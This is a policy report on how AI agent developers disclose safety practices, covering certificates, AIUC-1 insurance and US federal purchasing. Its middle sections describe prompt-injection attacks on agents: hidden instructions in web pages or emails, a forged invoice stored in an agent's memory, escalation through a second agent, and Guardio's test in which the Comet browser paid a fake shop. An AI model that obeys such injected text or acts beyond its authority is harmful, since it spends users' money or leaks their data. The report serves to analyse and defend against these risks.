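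Developers had from 12 December to 11 January to correct their entries. Only 23% replied, and only four of the thirty products received substantive comments, so few companies had confirmed that a blank entry was accurate. The holidays may have reduced the response.

### What developers had published

The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, and 135 of those 227 were about safety. This left 56% of the 240 safety fields blank, compared with 8% of the others. Enterprise platforms had the highest share of blank safety fields (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat applications (44%).

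The overall safety figure is a rough measure. One of its eight fields covers capability benchmarks, which are not a precaution, and another covers known incidents, where a blank may be good news. The general-purpose agent Manus had information in only one field. Staufer and colleagues also list it among the products with known incidents or security concerns, so that field presumably recorded a problem. The figures for individual practices are more informative.

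| Public information about | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| At least one compliance standard | 25 |
| A scheme for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| A safety or trust framework | 15 |
| Sandboxing (isolating the agent from other systems) | 9 |
| Capability benchmark results | 9 |
| Internal safety results | 5 |
| A system card for the agent | 4 |
| Outside testing of the agent | 3 |

Fifteen of the thirty products had a safety framework and ten had none. The paper does not explain how it classed the other five. The total of fifteen overstates adoption among followers, because a company-wide policy counted as a product's framework. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which have all published frameworks, make ten of the thirty products on the AI Agent Index website. If all ten were counted as having a framework, only five of the other twenty had one. Those five include products from Z.ai and from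 Microsoft, whose Responsible AI Standard qualified.

Compliance standards were much more common. Of the twenty-five products from outside China, twenty-four had a documented standard, compared with one of the five Chinese products. The category is broad, since it includes companies' own claims to follow laws such as the EU's data-protection regulation. Chinese companies may comply with standards without documenting it publicly.

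Developers of more autonomous products did not reliably disclose more about safety. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, thirteen of the products had frontier levels of autonomy, but developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent for only four of them.

These figures cannot show whether disclosure is improving. The researchers published a first edition covering 2024, but they have since changed the selection criteria and kept only nine fields the same.

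### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 examine

SOC 2 is an auditing standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An independent accountant examines a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type I report, the auditor assesses the design of the controls on a given date. For a Type II report, the auditor also assesses whether they worked over a period of months. The auditor might check who can read customer data, how quickly former employees lose access and who approves changes to the software. Companies often call the result a certification, as Cursor does on its website, but it is an auditor's opinion.

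A SOC 2 auditor does not normally try to trick an agent with a malicious web page or measure how often it exceeds its instructions. A company with excellent internal password controls could therefore still sell an agent that gives customers' passwords to strangers.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, deals with AI directly. To earn a certificate, an organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct problems. An outside body checks that this management system exists and works. The standard does not prescribe tests for dangerous capabilities or set a maximum failure rate, so two companies can hold the same certificate while accepting very different risks. ISO 14001 is similar in this respect, but its audits still seem to have improved compliance.

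Buyers' habits probably explain much of the gap between certificates and safety tests. Business customers have long asked software suppliers for a SOC 2 report before trusting them with data, so a young company that wants those customers has to get one. Few buyers have an equally standard way to ask whether an agent will follow instructions hidden in an email. Consistent with this, enterprise platforms had the most blanks on safety, and Staufer and colleagues say these platforms define safety mainly through compliance and data security.

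However, the researchers did not study buyers, and the certificates had other advantages. One audit can cover several products, and a company may have had its SOC 2 report before it sold any agents. Audits for ordinary certificates are also well established, whereas certificates designed for agents, such as AIUC-1, are new. The leaders hold ordinary certificates too, for example SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 for Anthropic's Claude Code. Agent companies have therefore copied the part of the leaders' practice that customers already recognised.

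### Why testing a model is not enough

Almost all thirty products use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and only the leading laboratories and Chinese developers run their own. A supplier's tests usually cannot cover the tools, memory and permissions that an agent company adds, so the company could only partly defend itself by saying that its supplier has already tested the model.

*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adapted from Perplexity's response to a US government consultation, explains the problem. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in a web page or email, a technique called indirect prompt injection. The result is a bad answer if the model can only talk, but a model with tools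 may send a message, spend money or delete a file.

Memory can delay the harm. Suppose an agent that handles invoices reads a forged letter with new bank details for a supplier and stores them. A month later a genuine invoice arrives, and the agent pays the thief. Neither the invoice nor the instruction to pay it is suspicious, so a test that gives the model one request at a time would miss the failure.

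Permissions are harder to enforce when agents work together. An agent that reads messages from the public may have no access to payroll records but be able to ask another agent that does. An attacker who controls the first agent can then get the records through the second, without either agent breaking its own access rules. Li and colleagues note that such failures are hard to trace because the decision is spread across several components. Some can happen without an attacker. For example, an agent that recovers from a crash may repeat a payment it had already made.

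OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has ranked ten categories of risk for agents. They include tool misuse, abuse of privileges, poisoned memory and cascading failures, according to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026). Most of these depend on the system around the model, so even a thorough model card would not cover them.

Often no single company can test every part of an agent. A model supplier does not know the customer's tools, and the business using the finished agent cannot inspect the model. A full evaluation is easier for ChatGPT Agent because OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software. Where control is divided, followers have a partial excuse for publishing less, but an agent company can still test the tools and permissions it has added.

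### Claude Code, Comet and Breeze

Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. It works in a programmer's command line, where it can edit files and run programs. By default it asks permission first, and users can confine it to certain folders and limit its network access. They can also switch on automatic approval, which lets it take many steps without asking.

Even this entry relies on tests of a model. Its fields for internal evaluations and outside testing both cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which has a section on the misuse of agents and results from an outside benchmark of attacks on tool use. Those tests are closer to real use than a set of chat questions, but they do not necessarily cover Claude Code's own permissions and sandbox. Staufer and colleagues are inconsistent about which products have agent-specific system cards. Their main findings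 list ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, while a case study lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

Perplexity's Comet is a browser with an assistant that can act on web pages, including sites where the user is logged in. The AI Agent Index places it at levels 4 to 5 on a five-level scale of autonomy. The user can stop the assistant but can do little to steer it while it works. The Index found SOC 2 compliance, defences against prompt injection and a scheme for reporting flaws, but no safety framework, internal safety results, outside testing or sandboxing.

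A test by the security company Guardio in August 2025 shows what a certificate can miss. Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch. Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue* reported that Comet put the watch in the basket and paid with saved card details. The model needed no dangerous knowledge to do this, only a saved card and permission to use it.

Perplexity had done more testing than its entry suggested. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that Perplexity hired the security firm to attack its Comet browser before launch, and that the testers extracted private emails. The audit took place in April 2025, but Trail of Bits did not publish this account until February 2026, after the researchers' cut-off date. Perplexity's security lead said the work helped the company close gaps before launch, but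 the browser maker Brave later found another prompt injection weakness in Comet.

Perplexity has also published results for BrowseSafe, a filter that scans web pages for hidden instructions. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reports that BrowseSafe's detection rate fell to 76% for multilingual attacks. This rate measures only the filter, not how often attacks can make the whole browser misbehave.

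HubSpot's Breeze agents do sales, marketing and customer-service work for other businesses. HubSpot has SOC 2 and other compliance credentials, and uses a protective filter on the underlying OpenAI models. Customers set up each agent from a template and decide whether its actions need approval. Approval is the default, but an agent triggered automatically, such as by a change to a customer record, can act without it. Breeze agents mainly use a company's internal databases and tools, which limits the damage they can do elsewhere.

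HubSpot commissioned a penetration test but did not publish its methods or results. HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* page lists the same three outside frameworks for all fourteen agents, whether they answer customers or suggest blog topics. One is the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, and the other two come from OWASP. The page doesn't report how any agent performed against them.

Buyers can find some independent evidence. G2's *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent*, a page on a software-review site, reports that the agent passed an average of 18.5 out of 50 tasks and scored 69% for policy compliance. G2 didn't test whether an attacker could take over the agent, but a business that has to choose its own safeguards would still want to know that the agent often departs from policy.

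Other platforms also leave important choices to their customers. The AI Agent Index's *Glean Agents* entry, for example, describes optional protection against prompt injection. This flexibility makes sense because a safeguard that suits a bank may obstruct a small shop. But a customer with no security staff may not know which safeguards it needs, and the platform's certificate will be the same whether or not the customer adds them.

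### Cursor and dependence on a few suppliers

Staufer and colleagues warn that reliance on three model families means one supplier's price rise, outage or weaker safeguards can affect many products. This reliance also helps evaluators, who can concentrate on a few models. Nine of the thirty products let users choose between suppliers.

The researchers excluded agents that only write code, but kept Claude Code because people can use it for general tasks. They considered but left out Cursor and Cognition's Devin and Windsurf. The results therefore provide little evidence about coding agents, which often have access to a company's most valuable software.

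Cursor has since reduced its dependence on the leaders' models. VentureBeat's *Cursor's new coding model Composer 2 is here* reported that the company had built Composer 2 by fine-tuning Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. Cursor's *Composer 2 technical report* gives the model's scores on coding tests, including 61.3 on a benchmark built from Cursor's own programming sessions. The newsletter writer handyai reported in *Model Drop* that the next version, Composer 2.5, came out without a system card.

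This change matters for safety because a company that uses GPT or Claude can at least point to its supplier's published safety tests, while Moonshot, which makes Kimi, is not known to have a safety framework. Cursor took on more of a model developer's work by training its own version of Kimi, but it did not publish a system card for Composer 2.5, so customers had less information than the leaders usually provide.

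SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Cursor (2026) presented Grok 4.6, which has a model card, as an early example of what the two companies could build together. Cursor may therefore acquire some of xAI's safety documentation through its new owner, though a card for Grok would not cover Cursor's agent.

Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, with a proposed cutoff date of 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken them before. It also said that its custom contracts help make large integrations safe, but it did not complain of any failure to test Cursor's agent. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI had reversed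 the decision by 3 December under a new deal with SpaceX.

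## Insurance and the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents

Most model suppliers and ordinary security auditors do not check how a finished agent behaves. An insurer that would have to pay for the agent's mistakes has more reason to check. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, sells a certificate for agents called AIUC-1 and arranges insurance for companies that earn it. Several agent companies held the certificate by late 2026, but only ElevenLabs, which makes voice software, appears to have announced an insurance policy based on it. Meanwhile, established insurers were preparing to exclude AI risks from their ordinary policies.

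### How insurance could spread safety practices

An insurer can require a company to take precautions, such as testing its agent, before selling it a policy. It can also charge less for a tested product or refuse to cover an untested one. As claims come in, the insurer learns which failures cost the most and can change its requirements to prevent them. These measures only affect companies that want insurance.

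In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared a tested agent to a car with airbags, which costs less to insure. He considers government regulation "hard to get right" and voluntary commitments too weak, and sees insurance as a third option. Kvist was Anthropic's first product employee, and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani was previously METR's chief operating officer. So both market pressure and professional ties to the leaders played a part here too.

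Claims data is the least developed part of the idea. A car insurer can set prices using millions of past accidents, but agents have existed for only a few years. AIUC offers insurers test results as a substitute. In July 2026, it also sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. The response proposes a common way to classify AI incidents and near misses. Each record would include the cause, the consequences and the control that limited the loss. If insurers pooled such records, a small agent company could learn from other companies' failures.

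Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its mistakes. Insurers usually respond by making the company pay the first part of any loss.

### When a discount repays the cost of a certificate

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose certification costs an agent company $60,000 a year in fees and staff time and earns it a 20% discount on its insurance.

| Invented example | Small company | Large company |
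|---|---|---|
| Yearly premium without a certificate | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Saving from the discount | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of certification | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Net result | Loss of $50,000 | Gain of $40,000 |

The 20% discount exceeds the $60,000 cost only if the premium is above $300,000. The small company would need another benefit, such as a new customer worth at least $50,000 a year in profit. A discount alone would therefore help small companies least, and they are also the least able to afford testing.

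The insurer gives up $100,000 a year on the large company, so it can afford the discount only if certification reduces expected claims by about that much. If the company faced a 3% yearly chance of a $10 million loss, certification would have to cut that chance to 2%. An insurer with 100 such customers would then expect two large claims a year instead of three, a difference that could easily be luck. The insurer would need many years of claims to show that the discount was justified.

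No insurer is known to have published a discount for AIUC-1. Kvist said only that agents that passed the audit could get better terms.

### What AIUC-1 requires

The July 2026 version of the standard, which AIUC attached to its filing, has 51 requirements in six groups.

| Group | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep customers' data separate; prevent leaks of personal data and passwords |
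| Security | 10 | Test resistance to attacks; keep the agent within its authorised actions |
| Safety | 12 | Test before deployment; have outsiders test for harmful answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent false answers and unsafe use of tools, and have outsiders test both |
| Accountability | 15 | Plan for failures; keep logs; tell users they are dealing with AI |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |

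The requirements break down into 130 more specific controls, half of them mandatory, according to Limebear's ElevenLabs guide, *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*. Which ones apply depends on what the agent can do. A voice agent, for instance, must meet requirements that a coding agent does not.

AIUC illustrates the method with an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The company must restrict the agent to approved tools, cap the number or value of its transactions and record what it does. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority or reach restricted data. These controls and tests address the dangers of a finished agent much more directly than a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does.

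Some of the precautions most relevant to severe risks are optional. According to AIUC's filing, the requirements to send high-risk outputs to a person for review and to let users pause or stop the agent are optional. Human approval before the agent uses a sensitive tool is also a supplementary control.

The requirement to keep model cards and similar documents is optional as well, and a company that adopts it does not have to publish them. Another requirement is that companies limit what they disclose about their systems, including performance figures, because attackers could use the information. That is a reasonable security measure, but it means an agent company can earn the certificate without publishing anything like a leader's system card.

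### Tests, audits and renewal

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Limebear. AIUC first looks for gaps in the company's safeguards, and the company fixes them. AIUC then attacks the working product, for example with hidden instructions or requests designed to produce false answers. An outside auditor examines the company's controls and evidence, and AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.

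The certificate lasts twelve months, but Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the customer-service company Intercom, says it stays valid only if the product is retested at least every three months. This is an advantage over an annual audit because an agent can change whenever its supplier updates the model.

Accounts of AIUC-1 differ on whether testing involves about 2,000 scenarios or more than 5,000. The standard does not set a number. Both figures could be right for different products or dates, because the tests depend on the agent's abilities and AIUC can revise them every quarter. The higher figure fits ElevenLabs, whose agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs did not announce how many of those tests its agents failed, which would be more useful to know than how many they took.

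Schellman, an American security auditor, was the first firm AIUC authorised to carry out AIUC-1 audits. BSI also offers them (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced its full accreditation on 4 November. In October AIUC formed a partnership with the AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes a single offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. Agent companies already buy SOC 2 reports, so a combined review could lead many more of them to have their agents tested.

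AIUC-1 also draws on several public frameworks. Its controls correspond to attacks on AI systems listed in MITRE ATLAS and to OWASP's ten risks for agents. Goldman reported that AIUC-1 incorporates parts of the EU's AI Act and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework. This overlap can save a company from documenting the same safeguard several times, but a certificate does not establish that the company complies with the Act.

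### Who has a certificate and who has insurance

Intercom announced AIUC-1 certification for its customer-service agent, Fin. Fieldguide, which sells agents to accounting firms, followed in May, with Schellman as its auditor (Fieldguide, 2026). The most recent company to be certified is BlackLine, whose software handles companies' financial operations (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

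| Company | Certified product | Announced | Policy based on AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom | Fin, a customer-service agent | After November 2025 | None known |
| ElevenLabs | Voice agents | By February 2026 | Yes |
| Fieldguide | Field Agents, for auditors and advisers | 6 May 2026 | None known |
| BlackLine | Financial operations platform | 18 November 2026 | None known |

Reports also name UiPath, which sells office automation. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, earned a certificate for a voice agent it built with ElevenLabs' software. ElevenLabs, Fieldguide and BlackLine each announced that they were the first in their category to earn one, which suggests that few of their direct rivals had a certificate.

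It is hard to tell how much certification changed these companies' behaviour. ElevenLabs already tested its agents against unusual cases and monitored live calls, so the certificate may mostly have confirmed existing work. The clearest evidence that safety practices spread comes from its customers. ElevenLabs estimates that an agent built on its platform starts with up to 75% of the requirements met. Immobiliare.it finished the process in four weeks, and its engineers spent less than two hours setting up the tests. A small company can therefore get much of the benefit of its supplier's precautions with little work, though the short setup time also suggests that certification required little new engineering.

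ElevenLabs announced its insurance policy in February 2026. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, reports that the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from an agent's false answers. For example, it could pay if a customer lost money because an agent gave them wrong information. Traditional insurers back the policy.

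ElevenLabs did not name the insurer or disclose the premium, exclusions or maximum payout when it announced the policy. It also left unclear whether the policy automatically protects every business that uses its agents. Without knowing the maximum payout, outsiders cannot judge how much pressure the policy creates for good testing, because an insurer would have far less reason to demand it under a policy that pays up to $100,000 than under one that pays up to $50 million.

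### Insurers' exclusions for generative AI

Many businesses may already have some cover for AI without having asked for it, because older liability policies do not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and they have begun to remove it. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big I, explains that insurers had asked for ways to deal with the new risk.

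Verisk described the exclusions to Insurance Journal for *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026):

- **CG 40 47** removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, when they arise from generative AI.
- **CG 40 48** removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
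- **CG 35 08** removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from policies on products and completed work.

Suppose a shop's chatbot gives a customer dangerous instructions for a heater, and the customer's house burns down. If the shop's policy includes the CG 40 47 exclusion, the insurer would not have to pay, and Verisk's description includes no exception for a chatbot that had passed a safety test. An exclusion like this gives a company a reason to avoid generative AI or buy separate insurance, but it encourages testing only if the separate insurer requires it.

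W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, went further in 2025 with an "absolute" AI exclusion for three other kinds of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which usually covers customers' financial losses from faulty services. This coverage matters more to most agent companies than general liability coverage, because an agent is more likely to send money to the wrong account than to injure someone.

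It is still unclear how many businesses have lost cover. In July 2026 Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use Verisk's exclusions. She expected "rapid adoption" of some version in most kinds of insurance. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, did not know how many insurers had adopted them, and no later count is known. McMullin also thought competition might hold some insurers back, since customers that use AI everywhere would find a policy with a broad exclusion less attractive.

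Lam argued that insurers might otherwise abandon customers altogether because they could not price the risk. Fenwick, a law firm, has found that exclusions are more common than explicit AI cover. It compares this with the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers first excluded cyber losses from ordinary policies and then sold separate policies for them. If AI insurance develops the same way, the exclusions will create demand for policies like AIUC's.

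### One company as author, tester, certifier and seller

The security specialist Lenny Zeltser sets out the main objection to AIUC's business in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* (Zeltser). AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that combining these roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC could lose both a certificate and an insurance customer if its test is strict.

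Outside auditors only partly reduce the problem, because each agent company chooses its own auditor, and one with a reputation for strictness may lose business. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies before 2008, a comparison Cohere's chief executive also made when criticising the White House accord. The agent company also chooses which products to certify, so a buyer has to check that the certificate covers the product it is buying.

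AIUC also helps companies prepare for its own tests. Schellman writes in an article for the Cloud Security Alliance that AIUC's staff work with the client to fix gaps before testing the product. Some certified companies have helped write the standard. Intercom calls itself a founding technical contributor, and ElevenLabs advises on the requirements for voice agents. Their experience is useful, but they have an interest in requirements that their own products can meet.

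AIUC's founders reply that the insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. Credit-rating agencies had no such stake in the securities they rated. But the strength of this incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. TBPN Digest reports that traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy, and AIUC is not known to have disclosed how it shares losses with them. If those insurers paid most of a $5 million claim on a certified agent, the main harm to AIUC might be lost future business and a damaged reputation.

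In that case the insurers would be a better check than AIUC's own stake. An insurer that kept paying claims on certified agents could demand harder tests or stop selling the policies. However, this would take time and wouldn't affect certified companies without such insurance.

AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and recommended that financial institutions be free to use other forms of assurance. It warned that reliance on a few assurance providers could cause "correlated false confidence". It also accepted that a certificate does not show that a particular customer has set up an agent safely. These concessions are sensible, but AIUC could answer the objection better by publishing failure rates from its tests and, later, insurance claims for certified and uncertified agents.

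### Model developers and catastrophic risks

AIUC-1 certifies agents, but for the most severe dangers it relies on the companies that make the underlying models. For biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, the main evidence it requires is the model developer's own test results. Monitoring users for signs that they are trying to build a weapon is optional. The requirement on cyberattacks has the same structure. An agent company that uses Claude or GPT could therefore submit the model developer's system card without testing for these dangers itself.

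This division of work is sensible because few agent companies employ weapons specialists, but it makes AIUC-1 dependent on the quality of the developer's tests. The standard also requires companies to assess their model suppliers, but the topics it lists are data handling, personal information, security and compliance, not dangerous capabilities.

Insurance suits everyday failures better than catastrophes. An insurer can cover a thousand agents that sometimes issue a wrong refund, because the losses are small and mostly independent. But if all thousand use the same model and an update makes it unreliable, the claims arrive together. A pandemic or an attack on a power grid could cost more than the insurer could pay. Test results and past claims would also be of little help in estimating the chance of an event that has never happened.

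A developer has little reason to insure against catastrophic damage, since it cannot lose more than it owns. An insurer would also cap its payout, so it would have less reason to prevent damage beyond that cap. No leading model developer is known to have bought a policy based on AIUC-1. AIUC had raised only $40 million by September 2026 (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*), while a catastrophe under California's law can mean more than $1 billion in damage.

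The certificate could still put some pressure on model developers through their customers. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on an open-weight model from Moonshot, which is not known to have published weapons-related safety tests. A company in Cursor's position would have trouble supplying the evidence needed for AIUC-1. It could commission tests, switch models or ask the developer to publish results. But no developer is known to have published safety tests because a customer needed them for a certificate.

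## Government and corporate purchasing: when buyers ask for safety and when they ask for less

A large enough customer, most obviously the US federal government, could make a developer publish its safety tests as a condition of sale. Insurers and certifiers have not yet made developers do this. Since December 2025, federal agencies have had to request a system card or similar document whenever they buy a language model. But a few months later, the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use Claude, and punished the company when it refused.

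### What federal agencies must request

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that directs agency spending, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers agencies' use of AI and requires them to test systems that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI. OMB's director issued a third memorandum, M-26-04, on 11 December 2025 (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). It carries out President Trump's executive order against "woke AI", which requires models the government buys to be truthful and politically neutral.

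An agency buying a language model must now request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the neutrality rules

The card is the only item that resembles a leader's safety practice. The memo notes that cards often include risks, safeguards and benchmark scores, but it does not specify what a card must include. A follower could satisfy the request with a card that reports no tests of whether the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, and nobody has to publish the card. The memo does not require a safety framework either.

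Agencies that think they need more information may ask, for example, what kinds of output the safety filters block, what bias tests found, and whether any training took place outside the United States. A vendor that sells another firm's model may also have to disclose any prompts, filters or fine-tuning it has added. These requests could produce some of the information that most agent companies do not publish, but agencies are supposed to limit them to matters relevant to truthfulness and neutrality.

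Unlike the voluntary pledges, the memo has a sanction. If a vendor breaks the neutrality terms and refuses to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract for default. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts a "free pass". The second complaint is a little too strong, because under the memo agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before using an option to extend them.

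The memo exempts national security systems and models that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its instructions in May.

### The General Services Administration's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can use. Its AI clause took effect on 19 October 2026, after two drafts and many complaints from industry. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. The contractor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that weakens safety guardrails.

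| Federal requirement | Where it appears | Closest practice among the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a model, system or data card | OMB memo | System cards |
| Request for an acceptable use policy | OMB memo | Usage policies |
| Government's right to test the model, including for safety | GSA clause | Outside testing |
| Notice within seven days of weaker guardrails | GSA clause | Publishing changes to a safety framework |
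| Factual and objective answers | Both | None |
| Protection of government data | GSA clause | Ordinary data security |
| Limits on foreign ownership or control | GSA clause | None |

The right to test may be the most useful of these, because the government does not have to rely on the vendor's own account. Whether testing spreads any safety practice depends on what the government tests for and whether vendors learn the results. An earlier draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), allowed the government to keep its benchmarks and methods secret. Secrecy would have stopped vendors from training their models to pass, but followers would have learned very little from the tests.

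Small companies that build on other firms' models complained that they would have to answer for suppliers they could not control. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company selling a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The first draft would have required the company to certify that its model supplier met every term, even though its only agreement with that supplier was a standard online contract it could not negotiate.

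The final clause eases this burden without removing it. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, contractors must use best efforts to check their subcontractors, pass the terms on to those that process government data, and report material violations within 72 hours. An agent company may therefore need a leader's cooperation to sell to a government agency that the leader could sell to directly.

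European public buyers can use standard contract clauses that require more information about the product itself. The European Commission hosts these clauses, which a group of procurement specialists updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk AI systems requires the supplier to manage and test for risks, provide technical documentation, allow human oversight and accept audits. A city buying software to assess benefit claims could use the clauses to learn how the finished product behaves, whereas a US federal agency could accept a card describing the underlying model. But the European clauses are voluntary, and they were designed to address harms such as unfair decisions, not help with biological weapons.

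### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. The following month he gave Anthropic a deadline to accept that language, and the company refused.

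The Pentagon argued that decisions about lawful military operations belong to the government, which answers to Congress, the courts and voters. It also argued that a supplier that could enforce its own rules might interrupt an operation at a critical moment. Officials added that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, and that they did not want weapons that operated without human involvement. On this view, Anthropic was demanding a veto over conduct the Pentagon did not intend.

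Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons by themselves. It also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can combine scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of a person's life. If so, a ban on unlawful surveillance would not cover everything that worried the company. The two sides therefore disagreed less about what the military should do now than about who should have the final say if the law turned out to permit something dangerous.

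On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. This went far beyond ending a contract, because military contractors were told they could not do even unrelated business with Anthropic. The company sued in March.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable reason to believe that the company would sabotage its model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The government was expected to fight the ruling, and a narrower case was still pending in a federal appeals court in Washington.

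*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling permanently blocks the wider penalties but leaves the military free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier. A buyer can still threaten to take its business elsewhere, which is the threat most followers face.

### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", but said it had kept protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. A few days later, after criticism, it added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

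The published contract language on weapons applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control, so it was weaker than a limit that would survive a change in policy. However, OpenAI's control of its own safety systems might prevent misuse that a written promise would not. Outsiders cannot tell which company's terms would have protected people better in practice.

xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work that same month. The Pentagon therefore found one leader and one follower willing to accept wording that Anthropic had refused.

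The dispute is good evidence that a large buyer can reward suppliers for weaker limits, but it did not make Anthropic abandon its own limits. Anthropic's usage policy of November 2026 still restricts use for weapons and surveillance, although the company can adjust its rules for governments. Anthropic had enough other customers to survive losing a contract and pay for a long lawsuit, whereas a start-up that depended on military sales might have given in.

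The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic concerns limits on customers, not tests of dangerous abilities or published frameworks. The Pentagon is not known to have asked Anthropic to test less. Anthropic dropped the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy in the week of the deadline, but that promise covered training and releasing models, and the company did not cite the dispute as a reason.

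### How the demand reached civilian agencies and then receded

GSA published its first draft clause in March, shortly after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", as the law firm Burr & Forman puts it in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The draft would have given civilian agencies a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have prohibited systems from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but would not have required suppliers to retrain their models.

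This could have affected safeguards unrelated to war. Suppose a public health agency asked a model about altering a virus, and a filter blocked the answer. The filter might be part of the supplier's safety framework, but if the supplier had adopted that framework voluntarily, the agency could have called it a discretionary policy. OMB was meanwhile telling agencies to request suppliers' acceptable use policies, while the GSA draft would have let agencies override those policies.

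Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA backed away from the licence in June after companies objected. The final clause is not known to include the broad licence, though it still overrides any conflicting supplier terms. GSA needed terms that many suppliers would accept, while the Pentagon needed only a few willing suppliers.

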